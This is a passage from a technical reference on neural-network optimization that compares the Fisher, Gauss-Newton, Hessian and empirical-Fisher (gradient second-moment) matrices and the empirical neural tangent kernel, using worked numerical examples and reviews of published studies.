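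Half the squared error is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian centered at f with variance 1 in each coordinate. The score with respect to the outputs is y − f. Its expected outer product is the covariance of that Gaussian, which is the identity, so Φ = A = I and F = G = JᵀJ/N.

For softmax cross-entropy, the score with respect to the logits is y − p, where y has a 1 for the sampled class and zeros elsewhere. The expectation of yyᵀ is diag(p), so the expected outer product of the score with itself is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is again A.

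Martens gives a general condition that covers both cases. F equals G when r is an exponential family and the network's outputs are its natural parameters. This means that, apart from a term that depends only on y,

log r(y | f) = fᵀT(y) − log Z(f)

where T(y) is some function of the label and Z(f) makes the probabilities add up to one. The label appears only in a term that is linear in f, so the second derivative with respect to f does not depend on it. Averaging over the model's labels then leaves the output curvature unchanged. The condition also covers a Poisson model for counts, provided that the network outputs the logarithm of the mean.

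The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) shows that F also equals G if, for each input, the output curvature has the same average over the real labels as over labels drawn from the model.

### When F and G differ

Suppose that a binary classifier outputs the probability p of class 1 directly, and that p = 0.8. If the label is 1, the loss is −log p and its second derivative is 1/p² = 1.5625. If the label is 0, the loss is −log(1 − p) and its second derivative is 1/(1 − p)² = 25. The Fisher factor averages these under the model's probabilities:

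Φ = 0.8 × 1.5625 + 0.2 × 25 = 6.25

So the example contributes a quarter as much to G as to F when the label is 1, and four times as much when the label is 0. If the training set contained this input many times and 80% of the labels were 1, the output curvature would average 6.25 and the two contributions would be equal, as Botev and colleagues' condition requires.

The discrepancy comes from where the network ends. Let z be the logit, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and dp/dz = p(1 − p) = 0.16. Multiplying each factor by 0.16² converts it to a multiple of ∇z∇zᵀ:

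| Real label | G if the network ends at the logit | G if the network ends at the probability | F in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

F depends only on the predicted distribution, so moving the boundary does not affect it. H does not change either, so any change in G comes with an equal and opposite change in R. Software that treats the softmax as the network's last layer computes a G that differs from F, even though the predictions and the loss are the same.

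Martens gives an example in which G is unusable. A network outputs the mean μ of a Gaussian and the logarithm γ of its variance. With μ = γ = 0 and a target of 2, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs is [[1, 2], [2, 2]], which has eigenvalues of about 3.56 and −0.56. The loss is therefore not convex in the outputs, and G can have negative curvature, which using G is meant to prevent. The Fisher factor at the same point is [[1, 0], [0, ½]], which is positive definite. Martens suggests using F here, or converting the outputs to the Gaussian's natural parameters before computing G, which gives the same matrix.

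### H equals F only if the predictions match the labels

With either of the two standard losses, F = G for any weights, trained or random. But since H = G + R, H equals F only when R is zero on the real labels, as it is when the network is linear in its weights or fits the labels exactly.

Martens adds a weaker condition for training sets in which the same input appears with several labels. R is zero if the errors for each input average to zero. For squared error, the output has to equal the average label, as it does when the network ab outputs 2 and the targets are 1 and 3. For a classifier, the predicted probabilities have to match the label frequencies. If an image appears ten times and eight of its labels are "cat", the network must give "cat" a probability of 0.8.

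In most image datasets, however, each image appears once with one label, so predictions match the training labels only if they give each label a probability of 1. A classifier can be right about the wider population and still have a nonzero R on the training set. Suppose that it gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 for each of 10,000 different images, and that class 1 is correct for 80% of such images. R is then zero on average over the labels the images could have received, but generally not for the labels they did receive. If the labels are independent and played no part in training, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.4/√10,000 = 0.004. If every image also has the same ∇²z, R is typically around 0.004∇²z in size. This estimate relies on independent errors, which a network trained on those labels no longer has.

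### The chi-squared bound

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, bound the difference between F and H when the match is imperfect:

‖F − H‖² ≤ β₁ D

The norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. β₁ is a bound on the average squared norm of the per-example Hessian under the model's labels. D is the chi-squared divergence between the data's label distribution t and the model's distribution r, averaged over inputs:

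D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y (tᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y))² / rᵢ(y)

The proof expresses F − H as a sum of per-example Hessians weighted by r − t, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the weights from the Hessians.

If t puts all its probability on one label, the inner sum simplifies to 1/pᵢ − 1, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss on that example is −log pᵢ, so D is the average of e^(loss) − 1. One badly wrong prediction can therefore dominate D. If 999 of 1,000 examples have a correct-class probability of 0.999 and the last has a probability of one in a million, the average loss is only 0.015, but D is about 1,000. If the last example were like the others, both would be about 0.001. This is why Thomas and colleagues warn that D tracks the loss poorly and that F and H need not get closer as training lowers the loss.

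A large bound does not prove that the difference is large, though. The absolute errors on any one example add up to at most 2, so the outlier contributes at most 0.002β to the largest absolute eigenvalue of R, where β bounds the second derivatives of the logits as in the previous section. In fact, since 1 − p is never greater than −log p, the earlier bound on R implies that

‖R‖ ≤ 2βL

for cross-entropy, where ‖R‖ is again the largest absolute eigenvalue. A low loss therefore does limit the absolute difference between H and F, as long as β does not grow. It doesn't limit the relative difference in the same way, because F also shrinks as the predictions become confident.

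The chi-squared bound is loose partly because β₁ includes the Gauss-Newton part of each Hessian, which cancels in F − H when it does not depend on the label. For squared error, the bound is useless when each input has a single exact target, because the divergence between a single point and a Gaussian is infinite. Thomas and colleagues derive another version with t in the denominator, but it is also infinite for ordinary class labels.

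### Does perfect accuracy make H equal F?

In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) study how biological systems can perform almost optimally while their parameters vary widely. As a test case, they use a ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, trained to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They argue that the Hessian at the optimum equals the Fisher matrix F, because perfect classification makes the predicted distribution equal to the true one. They then compute the eigenvalues of F.

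But perfect accuracy requires only that the correct class has the highest probability. With ten classes, a probability of 0.11 can be enough. Consider the network ab again, and let z = ab be the logit of a binary classifier with one training example, whose label is 1. Any positive z gives 100% accuracy.

| a and b | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Eigenvalues of F | Eigenvalues of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
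| 2 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.525 and 0 | 0.444 and 0.081 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.9997 | 0.00034 | 0.00670 and 0 | 0.00644 and 0.00026 |

In the first row, the top eigenvalue of F is 18% above the sharpness. In the second, the loss is almost 400 times lower, but the gap is still 4%. H's smaller eigenvalue is positive in both rows, while F's is zero. The two matrices become equal only as z goes to infinity, where both are zero.

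Bauer and colleagues also say their network reaches zero loss, which cross-entropy can only approach. If the loss is tiny, the absolute difference between H and F may be tiny too. However, their main finding concerns the thousands of very small eigenvalues, which spread almost evenly over many orders of magnitude, and R matters most in those directions. Their spectrum is evidence about F, but it does not show whether the Hessian's small eigenvalues behave the same way. They also replace the training average with an average over the true distribution of images, but training accuracy does not guarantee a match on new images. Finally, their printed formula for estimating F weights all ten classes equally instead of by predicted probability, though this may be only a misprint.

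Kim and colleagues handle the same step more carefully. They write H = F + R for softmax cross-entropy and explicitly assume that ‖R‖ ≤ ε, so the sharpness is at most ε above the top eigenvalue of F. They justify a small ε by citing a training loss close to zero rather than high accuracy.

Their experiments also suggest that the two eigenvalues are not interchangeable. They tested how well the sharpness and their KL measure, which approximates the top eigenvalue of F, each predict the gap between test and training error on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation with the gap was 0.51 for the KL measure and 0.52 for the sharpness in a small convolutional network, but 0.37 and −0.12 in a larger Wide ResNet. R may not be the cause of the different results for the two measures, because the KL measure also used finite perturbations and a separate set of unlabeled images.

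### What F means for an image classifier

An image classifier can train with either loss, and F is a different matrix in each case.

With squared error on one-hot labels (a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), F = JᵀJ/N, which is the Fisher matrix of a Gaussian model rather than of a distribution over classes. For CIFAR-10, a label drawn from this model is a point in ten-dimensional space, equal to the network's outputs plus independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Two one-hot labels are only √2 ≈ 1.4 apart, so the drawn label will usually look nothing like a class label. F therefore measures how far the raw outputs move when the parameters change. Applying a softmax to the outputs of such a network and computing the Fisher matrix of the resulting class probabilities gives a different matrix, which is not the G of the training loss.

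The variance of the Gaussian is also a convention. Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, derive F = JᵀJ/(Nσ²) for a general variance σ². F is on the right scale to compare with H only if σ² matches the loss, which means σ² = 1 for half the squared error and σ² = 5 for PyTorch's default squared error with ten outputs.

Under cross-entropy, F is the Fisher matrix of the network's predicted distribution over classes, and the softmax factor A = diag(p) − ppᵀ is between Jᵀ and J. No eigenvalue of A exceeds ½. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) proves this from the fact that, for a unit vector v, vᵀAv is the variance of v's entries under p, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. The entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most 2/4 = ½. The largest eigenvalue reaches ½ when two classes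 have probability ½ each.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives a sharper bound for any particular prediction, in which the largest eigenvalue of A is at most the largest value of 2pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the classes. When all ten classes are equally likely, as is roughly true at the start of training, the bound is 0.18 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.1. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so A also has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. JᵀJ gives that direction full weight.

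Under cross-entropy, the top eigenvalue of F is therefore at most half that of JᵀJ/N, and usually far less once the network is confident. Rescaling JᵀJ/N does not make it equal F, because A differs from example to example. Take a binary classifier with a single logit, two parameters and two training examples. The first example has a correct-class probability of 0.99 and a logit gradient of (3, 0). The second has a probability of 0.5 and a gradient of (0, 1). JᵀJ/N is diagonal with entries 4.5 and 0.5, so its top eigenvector points along the first parameter. F multiplies the examples' contributions by 0.0099 and 0.25, which gives diagonal entries of about 0.045 and 0.125, so its top eigenvector points along the second parameter.

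## The gradient second-moment matrix, often called the empirical Fisher

Computing F takes gradients for labels drawn from the model's predictions, but training already produces gradients for the real labels. Using those instead gives the gradient second-moment matrix:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with its real label. C and F differ only in where the labels come from, but F measures curvature, while C mostly measures how much the gradient varies between examples. C can be zero even where the loss curves sharply.

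### What the real labels change

F equals an expected Hessian because ∇²r/r averages to zero over the model's own labels. It need not do so over the real labels. Averaging the same identity over the training set gives

H = C − (1/N) Σᵢ ∇²rᵢ / rᵢ

where rᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the real label of example i. C is therefore close to H only if the last term happens to be small.

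The average of the gᵢ is the full gradient ∇L, and subtracting its outer product from C leaves the covariance of the gradients:

S = C − ∇L∇Lᵀ

S, the centered version of C, describes the noise in SGD. The gradient of a mini-batch of B independently drawn examples has covariance S/B. Most training code draws examples without replacement. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) shows that this multiplies the covariance by about 1 − B/N, so the noise disappears when the batch is the whole training set.

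C and S are equal wherever ∇L is zero, but they can differ greatly early in training. If every example had the same gradient g, SGD would have no noise and S would be zero, but C would be ggᵀ. However, Frans, Levine and Abbeel (2025), in *A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training*, found that centering made no practical difference in their work on optimizers.

### Two meanings of "empirical"

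Authors close to statistics use "empirical Fisher" for what this reference calls F, because F averages over the training inputs instead of the true input distribution. Many machine learning papers use the same name for C. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) follows the first usage and warns that people often put the true labels into the formula by mistake. Its matrix needs no true labels, so the method can run on random inputs.

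C is also easy to confuse with a sampled estimate of F, which draws one label per example from the model. The code is almost identical, but only the sampled estimate equals F on average. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the two require the same amount of computation, although an optimizer that already has the real-label gradients saves a backward pass by using C.

*Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, replaces the model's distribution with one that puts all its probability on the correct label, on the grounds that this label matters most for the loss. But when the model is confident in the correct label, most of F comes from the wrong ones. Take a binary classifier that gives the correct class probability p. The correct label contributes p(1 − p)² to the coefficient of ∇z∇zᵀ in F, and the wrong label contributes (1 − p)p². These add up to p(1 − p), so the correct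 label's share is 1 − p. At p = 0.99, the wrong label accounts for 99% of F. C leaves that label out, and its coefficient is (1 − p)², which is 99 times smaller than F's at this p.

### C vanishes when the network fits the data

With one output and half the squared error, gᵢ = eᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so

C = (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ² ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ and F = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each example's contribution to C is its contribution to F times its squared error. At interpolation C is zero, while F equals the Hessian. The network ab at a = 2 and b = 1 shows the effect:

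| Target | Error | Top eigenvalue of H | Top eigenvalue of F | Top eigenvalue of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.77 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.85 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 5.08 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

C equals F at a target of 1 only because the error there is 1. At a target of 1.9, applying the 2/η rule to C would allow a step size of 40, about a hundred times the limit of 0.39 from H.

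When the network has several outputs, C has the same form as G, but eᵢeᵢᵀ replaces the output curvature Aᵢ. The matrix eᵢeᵢᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so each example adds at most one direction to C. Under squared error with ten outputs, each example can add up to ten directions to G.

### More data does not turn C into F

Thomas and colleagues give an example in which C can differ from the Hessian and F even when the model fits as well as it can. The task is to estimate the mean of data points xᵢ by minimizing the average of ½‖xᵢ − θ‖². The Hessian is the identity everywhere, and so is F, because this loss corresponds to a Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. The gradient for each point is gᵢ = θ − xᵢ, so at the minimum, where θ is the sample mean, C is the covariance of the data. As the sample grows, C converges to the true covariance, which can be any covariance matrix.

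Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 3 in one coordinate and 0.1 in the other. C then has diagonal entries 9 and 0.01. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H reaches the mean in one step. Using the inverse of this C would multiply the error in the first coordinate by 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89 and the error in the second by 1 − 100 = −99.

The model gets the mean right but assumes the wrong variance, as squared error also does for one-hot labels.

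### The arguments for using C as a stand-in for F

The main argument assumes a well-specified model, meaning one that can represent the true distribution of labels given inputs. At the parameters where the model matches that distribution, the real labels are samples from the model's distribution, so C is a sampled estimate of F and converges to it as the number of examples grows. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019) use this reasoning in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* to argue that C, F and H are approximately equal late in training.

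Kunstner and colleagues accept the theorem but doubt that its conditions hold for neural networks. A model can perform well without being well specified. In their logistic regression examples, C matched F on a problem where the classifier was 73% accurate, but not on misspecified problems where it was at least 85% accurate. This mismatch can remain at the minimum, however much data is used.

A very flexible network might avoid misspecification, but it needs enough data for its capacity. Large networks can fit their training labels almost perfectly, and the individual gradients, and therefore C, then approach zero. Under squared error, H generally stays nonzero. Under cross-entropy, C shrinks faster than H because C has the factor (1 − p)² where H has p(1 − p).

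*Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion classification from brain recordings, reports that C approached F as the sample grew, and that about 500 samples gave a reasonable approximation. It also notes that F can be a poor proxy for the Hessian when the model is misspecified. Misspecification generally makes C differ from F too, so the figure of 500 is specific to that network and dataset.

The argument also doesn't cover parameters far from the optimum, where most of the optimization happens. With one parameter and one example, C = g², so dividing the gradient by C gives 1/g, and the step grows as the gradient shrinks. Kunstner and colleagues compared steps that use the inverse of C with natural gradient steps, which use the inverse of F. On one standard regression dataset, the two sometimes pointed in almost opposite directions. On one classification dataset, the directions agreed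 but the step lengths were poor, and on another, C worked well.

Another defense is that C is itself a Gauss-Newton matrix. This is true if the network's output is taken to be the predicted probability of the correct label, p, and the loss is −log p. In the earlier example with p = 0.8, the Gauss-Newton factors for such a network are 0.04 and 0.64, the same as in C. Kunstner and colleagues reply that dropping the residual term makes sense only if a good fit can make it vanish, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs must be able to reach zero. The derivative of −log p is −1/p, whose size is never below 1. They propose adding this requirement to the definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix. Read strictly, it would also exclude softmax cross-entropy with one-hot labels, whose errors never reach zero.

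Some researchers use C mainly because it is convenient. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) finds that C is still common in elastic weight consolidation, a method that preserves performance on old tasks by penalizing changes to parameters with large diagonal Fisher entries. Those who defend using C argue that the exact F takes a lot of computation and that the two matrices should be similar at a good optimum. But if a network fits the old task very well, C is close to zero, and so is the penalty at any fixed strength.

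### Why optimizers based on C can still work

Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its squares, which is roughly the square root of the corresponding diagonal entry of C. The square root prevents the steps from growing as the gradient shrinks, since g/√(g²) is always 1 or −1, but it takes Adam even further from the natural gradient. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that optimizers based on C may succeed because they take smaller steps where the gradient is noisy, though they say this needs more study.

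Frans and colleagues built an optimizer that computes eigenvectors from an approximation to C, discards the eigenvalues and takes steps of equal size along each eigenvector. With a 160-million-parameter Transformer, it needed about 44% as many steps as Adam to reach the same validation loss, averaged over language modeling, image classification and image generation. So the eigenvectors of C can be useful to an optimizer even if its eigenvalues are poor estimates of curvature.

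### How C and H can share directions but not scale

In *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019), Li, Gu and colleagues compared C and H throughout training. They used fully connected ReLU networks with cross-entropy on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and synthetic data made of ten Gaussian clusters. The ten leading eigenvectors of C soon spanned almost the same subspace as those of H and did so until training ended, but the eigenvalues differed. On the synthetic data with clean labels, C almost vanished. With 15% random labels, its top eigenvalues near convergence were at least ten times smaller than those of H. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were similar. This contradicts the claim by Zhu and colleagues that C and H are nearly equal near a minimum.

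Sharing a subspace is weaker than sharing eigenvectors. The diagonal matrices with entries (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) have the same leading two-dimensional subspace, but their top eigenvectors are perpendicular.

Squared error with one output shows how the directions can match when the scales do not. If the size of an example's error is unrelated to its output gradient, the factors eᵢ² average out:

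C ≈ (average squared error) × G = 2L × G

C and G then have nearly the same eigenvectors, but C's eigenvalues shrink in proportion to the loss. Thomas and colleagues show that in linear regression with the same noise variance σ² for every input, C = σ²H at the true parameters with unlimited data. If σ is 0.1, C is 100 times smaller than H, and if σ is 3, it is nine times larger. Both cases occur in practice, and Thomas and colleagues found C to be larger than H in their networks. If the errors are larger for some kinds of input than for others, the eigenvectors can differ too.

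Alignment measures such as the cosine similarity between two matrices do not depend on this overall factor. Kühn and Rosenow review several reports of strong alignment near a minimum, and they assume in their own theory that C is proportional to H.

### Noise grows faster than curvature under cross-entropy

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the noise covariance is generally not even proportional to the Hessian H. H is the average of hᵢ, the Hessian of the loss on example i, but they find that the noise covariance follows the average of hᵢ².

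The derivation pairs each example in one mini-batch with a similar example of the same class in another. Suppose the two examples produce inputs a and a + Δa to a layer with weights W. A small weight change ΔW with ΔW a = W Δa has the same effect on the layer's output as replacing the first input with the second. The difference between the two gradients is then approximately hᵢ times this weight change. If the weight changes are spread evenly over all directions, the covariance of the gradient differences is proportional to the average of hᵢ². The even spread is an assumption, and so are the conditions that the paired inputs are close together and the individual gradients are small.

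To test the result, they trained small ReLU networks without biases on three, six or ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using plain SGD. They then took one fully connected layer with about 2,500 weights and measured the noise variance and the curvature along its leading Hessian eigenvectors, usually at least several hundred of them. They fitted a power law, noise ∝ curvature^γ, where γ = 1 means that the noise variance is proportional to the curvature.

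| Data and network | γ, squared error | γ, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96 to 1.07 | 1.14 to 1.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98 to 1.03 | 1.31 to 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00 to 1.12 | 1.27 to 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00 to 1.04 | 1.08 to 1.10 |

The ranges cover the different numbers of classes, with four runs for each. With an exponent of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has 1,000 times the noise variance. The squared-error networks applied a softmax before the loss, so their output curvature was not the identity.

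Zhang and colleagues traced the difference between the losses to the examples with the greatest curvature. Under cross-entropy, these examples tend to curve along the sharpest directions of the full loss. When they replaced the examples' largest eigenvalues with their average, the cross-entropy exponent fell toward 1, while the squared-error results barely changed. They don't identify the underlying cause, but one possibility comes from the binary classifier. When the classifier is confident, an example's factor is about 1 − p in H and (1 − p)² in C, so C gives extra weight to the examples that curve most.

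These results are compatible with the earlier reports of alignment, because H and H² have the same eigenvectors. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average normalized off-diagonal entry of the noise covariance, written in the Hessian's eigenvectors, was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation. Another standard test, which measures how far the two matrices are from commuting, gave less favorable scores, sometimes worse than those for the random rotation. The team thinks this is because the test is heavily weighted toward a few leading directions.

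In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, the approximation between C and F fails. They present this as a failure of the Fisher approximation to the Hessian, but F and H are equal under cross-entropy within any single layer of a ReLU network, because the residual term is zero there. The exponent also varies by layer. In a network with four hidden layers, it is smaller in layers closer to the output. Several layers together need not follow a single power law, so an exponent from one layer cannot be used to convert the noise covariance of a whole network into its sharpness.

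## The empirical neural tangent kernel and the eigenvalues it shares

G, F and C each have one row per parameter, while the empirical neural tangent kernel K has one row for each output on each example. K still has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JᵀJ. Under squared error, K/N, G and F therefore have the same largest eigenvalue for any network. The largest eigenvalue of H can differ because H contains R.

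### Definition

K is the matrix JJᵀ. Its entry for output k on example i and output l on example j is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the parameters:

K[(i,k), (j,l)] = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) · ∇fₗ(xⱼ)

If an entry of K is positive, a small parameter step along the gradient of either of its two outputs raises both. The labels do not appear in K, but they affect it during training by influencing the parameter updates.

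The network f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) extends the network ab to inputs with two coordinates. With a = 2 and b₁ = b₂ = 1, the output is 2 on both of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradients with respect to (a, b₁, b₂) are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), so K = [[5, 1], [1, 5]], which has eigenvalues 6 and 4. The off-diagonal entry is nonzero because both outputs depend on a.

Many papers use "neural tangent kernel" for a different object, the limit of K as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2019) describes this limit, which depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the random draw of the initial weights, and stays constant over any finite training time. Its entries that pair two different outputs are zero.

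"Empirical" means that K is computed from an actual network at its current parameters, and none of this has to hold for such a network. In *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, Kopitkov and Indelman (2019) trained a six-layer network with 264,193 parameters to reproduce the Mona Lisa from 10,000 sampled points. The eigenvalues of K grew throughout the 600,000 training steps.

### How K drives the outputs

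Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇L. If e is the list of all Nm errors, then ∇L = Jᵀe/N. The outputs change at the rate J dθ/dt, so

df/dt = −(1/N) K e

An error on one example therefore moves the output on another in proportion to their entry in K.

Under squared error the targets are fixed, so the errors follow the same equation, de/dt = −(1/N) K e. If K is constant, the part of e along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ shrinks like exp(−κt/N). Gradient descent with step size η is then stable only if κ/N < 2/η. In 2019, Kopitkov and Indelman saw the top eigenvalue of K level off at about 2N/η, two years before Cohen and colleagues described the edge of stability.

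Under cross-entropy, the logits follow the same equation with e = p − y, but the probabilities are not linear in the logits. The errors therefore follow de/dt = −(1/N) AKe, where A, the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the logits, changes with the predictions.

### Why K and JᵀJ share their nonzero eigenvalues

Suppose that u is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ > 0, so that JJᵀu = κu. Let v = Jᵀu. Then

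JᵀJv = Jᵀ(JJᵀu) = κJᵀu = κv

and v is not zero, because Jv = κu. So v is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. In the other direction, if JᵀJv = κv, then Jv is an eigenvector of K. When several independent eigenvectors have the same κ, multiplying them by Jᵀ keeps them independent, because multiplying by J afterward returns κ times the originals. Each nonzero eigenvalue therefore occurs equally often in both matrices, and only the number of zeros differs.

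In the example, u = (1, 1) gives v = (2, 2, 2), with eigenvalue 6, and u = (1, −1) gives v = (0, 2, −2), with eigenvalue 4. JᵀJ has a third eigenvector, (2, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 0, so moving the parameters along it changes neither output to first order.

The eigenvectors of K and JᵀJ cannot be equal, since they have different numbers of entries and different meanings. As *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) notes for a closely related matrix, K acts on changes in the outputs and JᵀJ on changes in the parameters. Moving the parameters along an eigenvector v of JᵀJ changes the outputs along the corresponding eigenvector u of K.

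Under squared error, G = F = JᵀJ/N, so K/N, G and F have the same nonzero eigenvalues, which are 3 and 2 in the example. This holds for any architecture and any weights, trained or random, however badly the network fits the data. Measuring the largest eigenvalue of each matrix and finding all three equal therefore only confirms that the code works, and any difference comes from a numerical error, a bug or a mismatch in the data, outputs or scaling. Experiments on image classifiers also report a sharpness close to this shared largest eigenvalue, which is an empirical finding because R could have made the sharpness different.

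It is easy to mismatch the kernel's normalization. In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, Agarwala and Pennington (2024) divide JJᵀ by the total number of outputs across all examples. This suits their loss, which also averages over outputs, but with ten classes the result is a tenth of K/N, where N is the number of examples.

The other concerns the choice of parameters. Theorists often write a weight as W = σω/√M, where M is the width of the previous layer, and treat ω as the parameter. The network computes the same function, but its gradient with respect to ω is σ/√M times its gradient with respect to W. With σ = 1 and M = 1,000, each weight contributes 1,000 times less to K. Karakida, Akaho and Amari warn in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) that K and F share eigenvalues only if both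 use the same parameters.

### Several outputs and cross-entropy

The proof does not depend on the number of outputs. With ten classes, K simply has ten rows per image.

Under cross-entropy, G = JᵀAJ/N, where A is now the block-diagonal matrix with one output curvature block Aᵢ per example. No block has a negative eigenvalue, so A has a symmetric square root A^½. If Q = A^½J, then G = QᵀQ/N. The same proof, with Q in place of J, shows that G shares its nonzero eigenvalues with

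QQᵀ/N = (1/N) A^½ K A^½

The matrix A^½KA^½ is the output-weighted kernel. Since F = G for softmax cross-entropy, F has these eigenvalues too. In the earlier binary classifier with two examples, the output-weighted kernel divided by N has the same eigenvalues as F, about 0.045 and 0.125, while K/N has 4.5 and 0.5.

Jacot and colleagues use AK, which is not symmetric but has the same nonzero eigenvalues. For a binary classifier the weight is p(1 − p), which peaks at ¼. (Their printed formula peaks at ⅓ because it has a 1 where there should be a 2.)

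K without the weights can be a very poor measure of curvature under cross-entropy. Karakida and colleagues trained five networks of width 2,000 on 100 artificial examples in two classes. The top eigenvalue of JᵀJ/N barely changed during training, while that of F fell toward zero as the predictions became confident.

### Solving a smaller system

The same algebra can shrink the linear system in a Gauss-Newton step. For a batch of B examples, the step d solves

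(JᵀAJ/B + λI) d = −Jᵀe/B

where λ > 0 is a damping constant. This is a system of P equations. Korbit, Adeoye and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Gauss-Newton Optimization for Training Deep Neural Networks*, solve (AK + BλI)δ = e instead and set d = −Jᵀδ. The two steps are equal because

Jᵀ(AJJᵀ + BλI) = (JᵀAJ + BλI)Jᵀ

The smaller system has only one equation for each output on each example. Building K can still take a lot of memory. With 128 images, ten classes and ten million parameters, J has 12.8 billion entries and takes up about 51 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The number of equations also grows with the number of classes, which Korbit and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The solution is exact for G but not for H, because R does not factor through J.

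### Shortcuts that break the identity

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, K has 500,000 rows and takes up about a terabyte. Many researchers therefore keep only one number per example, which makes the matrix 100 times smaller. Some use the first logit, and others use the sum of the logits divided by √m, which *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) calls the pseudo-NTK.

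Both shortcuts make sense for very wide networks with random weights. In these networks, the gradients of different outputs are nearly perpendicular and each output has nearly the same kernel, so one kernel describes them all. But the same paper finds that K is far from diagonal across outputs in most practical networks.

Neither shortcut preserves the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. For example, if a network has one parameter θ and outputs 3θ and −3θ on a single input, then JᵀJ is 9 + 9 = 18, and K = [[9, −9], [−9, 9]] also has a top eigenvalue of 18. But the first-logit kernel is 9 and the pseudo-NTK is 0. With this scaling, the top eigenvalue of either shortcut kernel can't exceed that of K, but it can be far smaller.

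Summing the logits is an especially poor choice for studying curvature under cross-entropy, because the pseudo-NTK measures only changes that add the same number to every logit, and the output-weighted kernel gives those changes no weight. With two classes, the correct single output is the difference between the logits.

These shortcuts mostly serve other purposes, such as approximating a network's predictions or selecting training data. A kernel can be good enough for those tasks and still give the wrong top eigenvalue for G. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) applies a rescaled pseudo-NTK to pretrained language models. The original guarantee covers random weights, so the paper needs further assumptions to extend it to pretrained ones. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026), which concerns the value of individual training examples, discusses both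 shortcuts as ways to save computation.

### How R is related to changes in K

K contains only first derivatives of the network, but the way it changes depends on second derivatives. Under gradient flow, each row of J changes at the rate

d/dt ∇fₖ(xᵢ) = −∇²fₖ(xᵢ) ∇L

Agarwala and Pennington derive the corresponding update for SGD in a model whose second derivatives are constant. The change in K depends on the product of each matrix ∇²fₖ(xᵢ) with the loss gradient, whereas R is the sum of the same matrices weighted by the errors.

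If the network is linear in its parameters, R is zero and K never changes. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, also prove the converse, that K is the same at all parameter values only if the network is linear in them. In a network that is not linear in its parameters, K can still be constant along one training run, and R can still be zero at individual points. The network ab gives an example of each.

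- **R vanishes but K changes.** Start gradient flow at a = 2 and b = 1 with a target of 10. The flow keeps a² − b² at 3, so K = a² + b² rises from 5 to √409 ≈ 20.2 by the time the output reaches the target. R starts with eigenvalues ±8 and ends at zero.
- **K is constant but R does not vanish.** Start at a = b = 0 with a target of 1. The gradient is zero, so the parameters and K never move. G is zero, and R, with eigenvalues ±1, is the whole Hessian.

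A close match between H and G at the end of training therefore doesn't show that the kernel was constant, and R may be nonzero even when the kernel is constant.

Liu and colleagues explain why K changes so little in some wide networks. Take one hidden layer of M units and a single number x as input:

f(x) = (1/√M) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼx)

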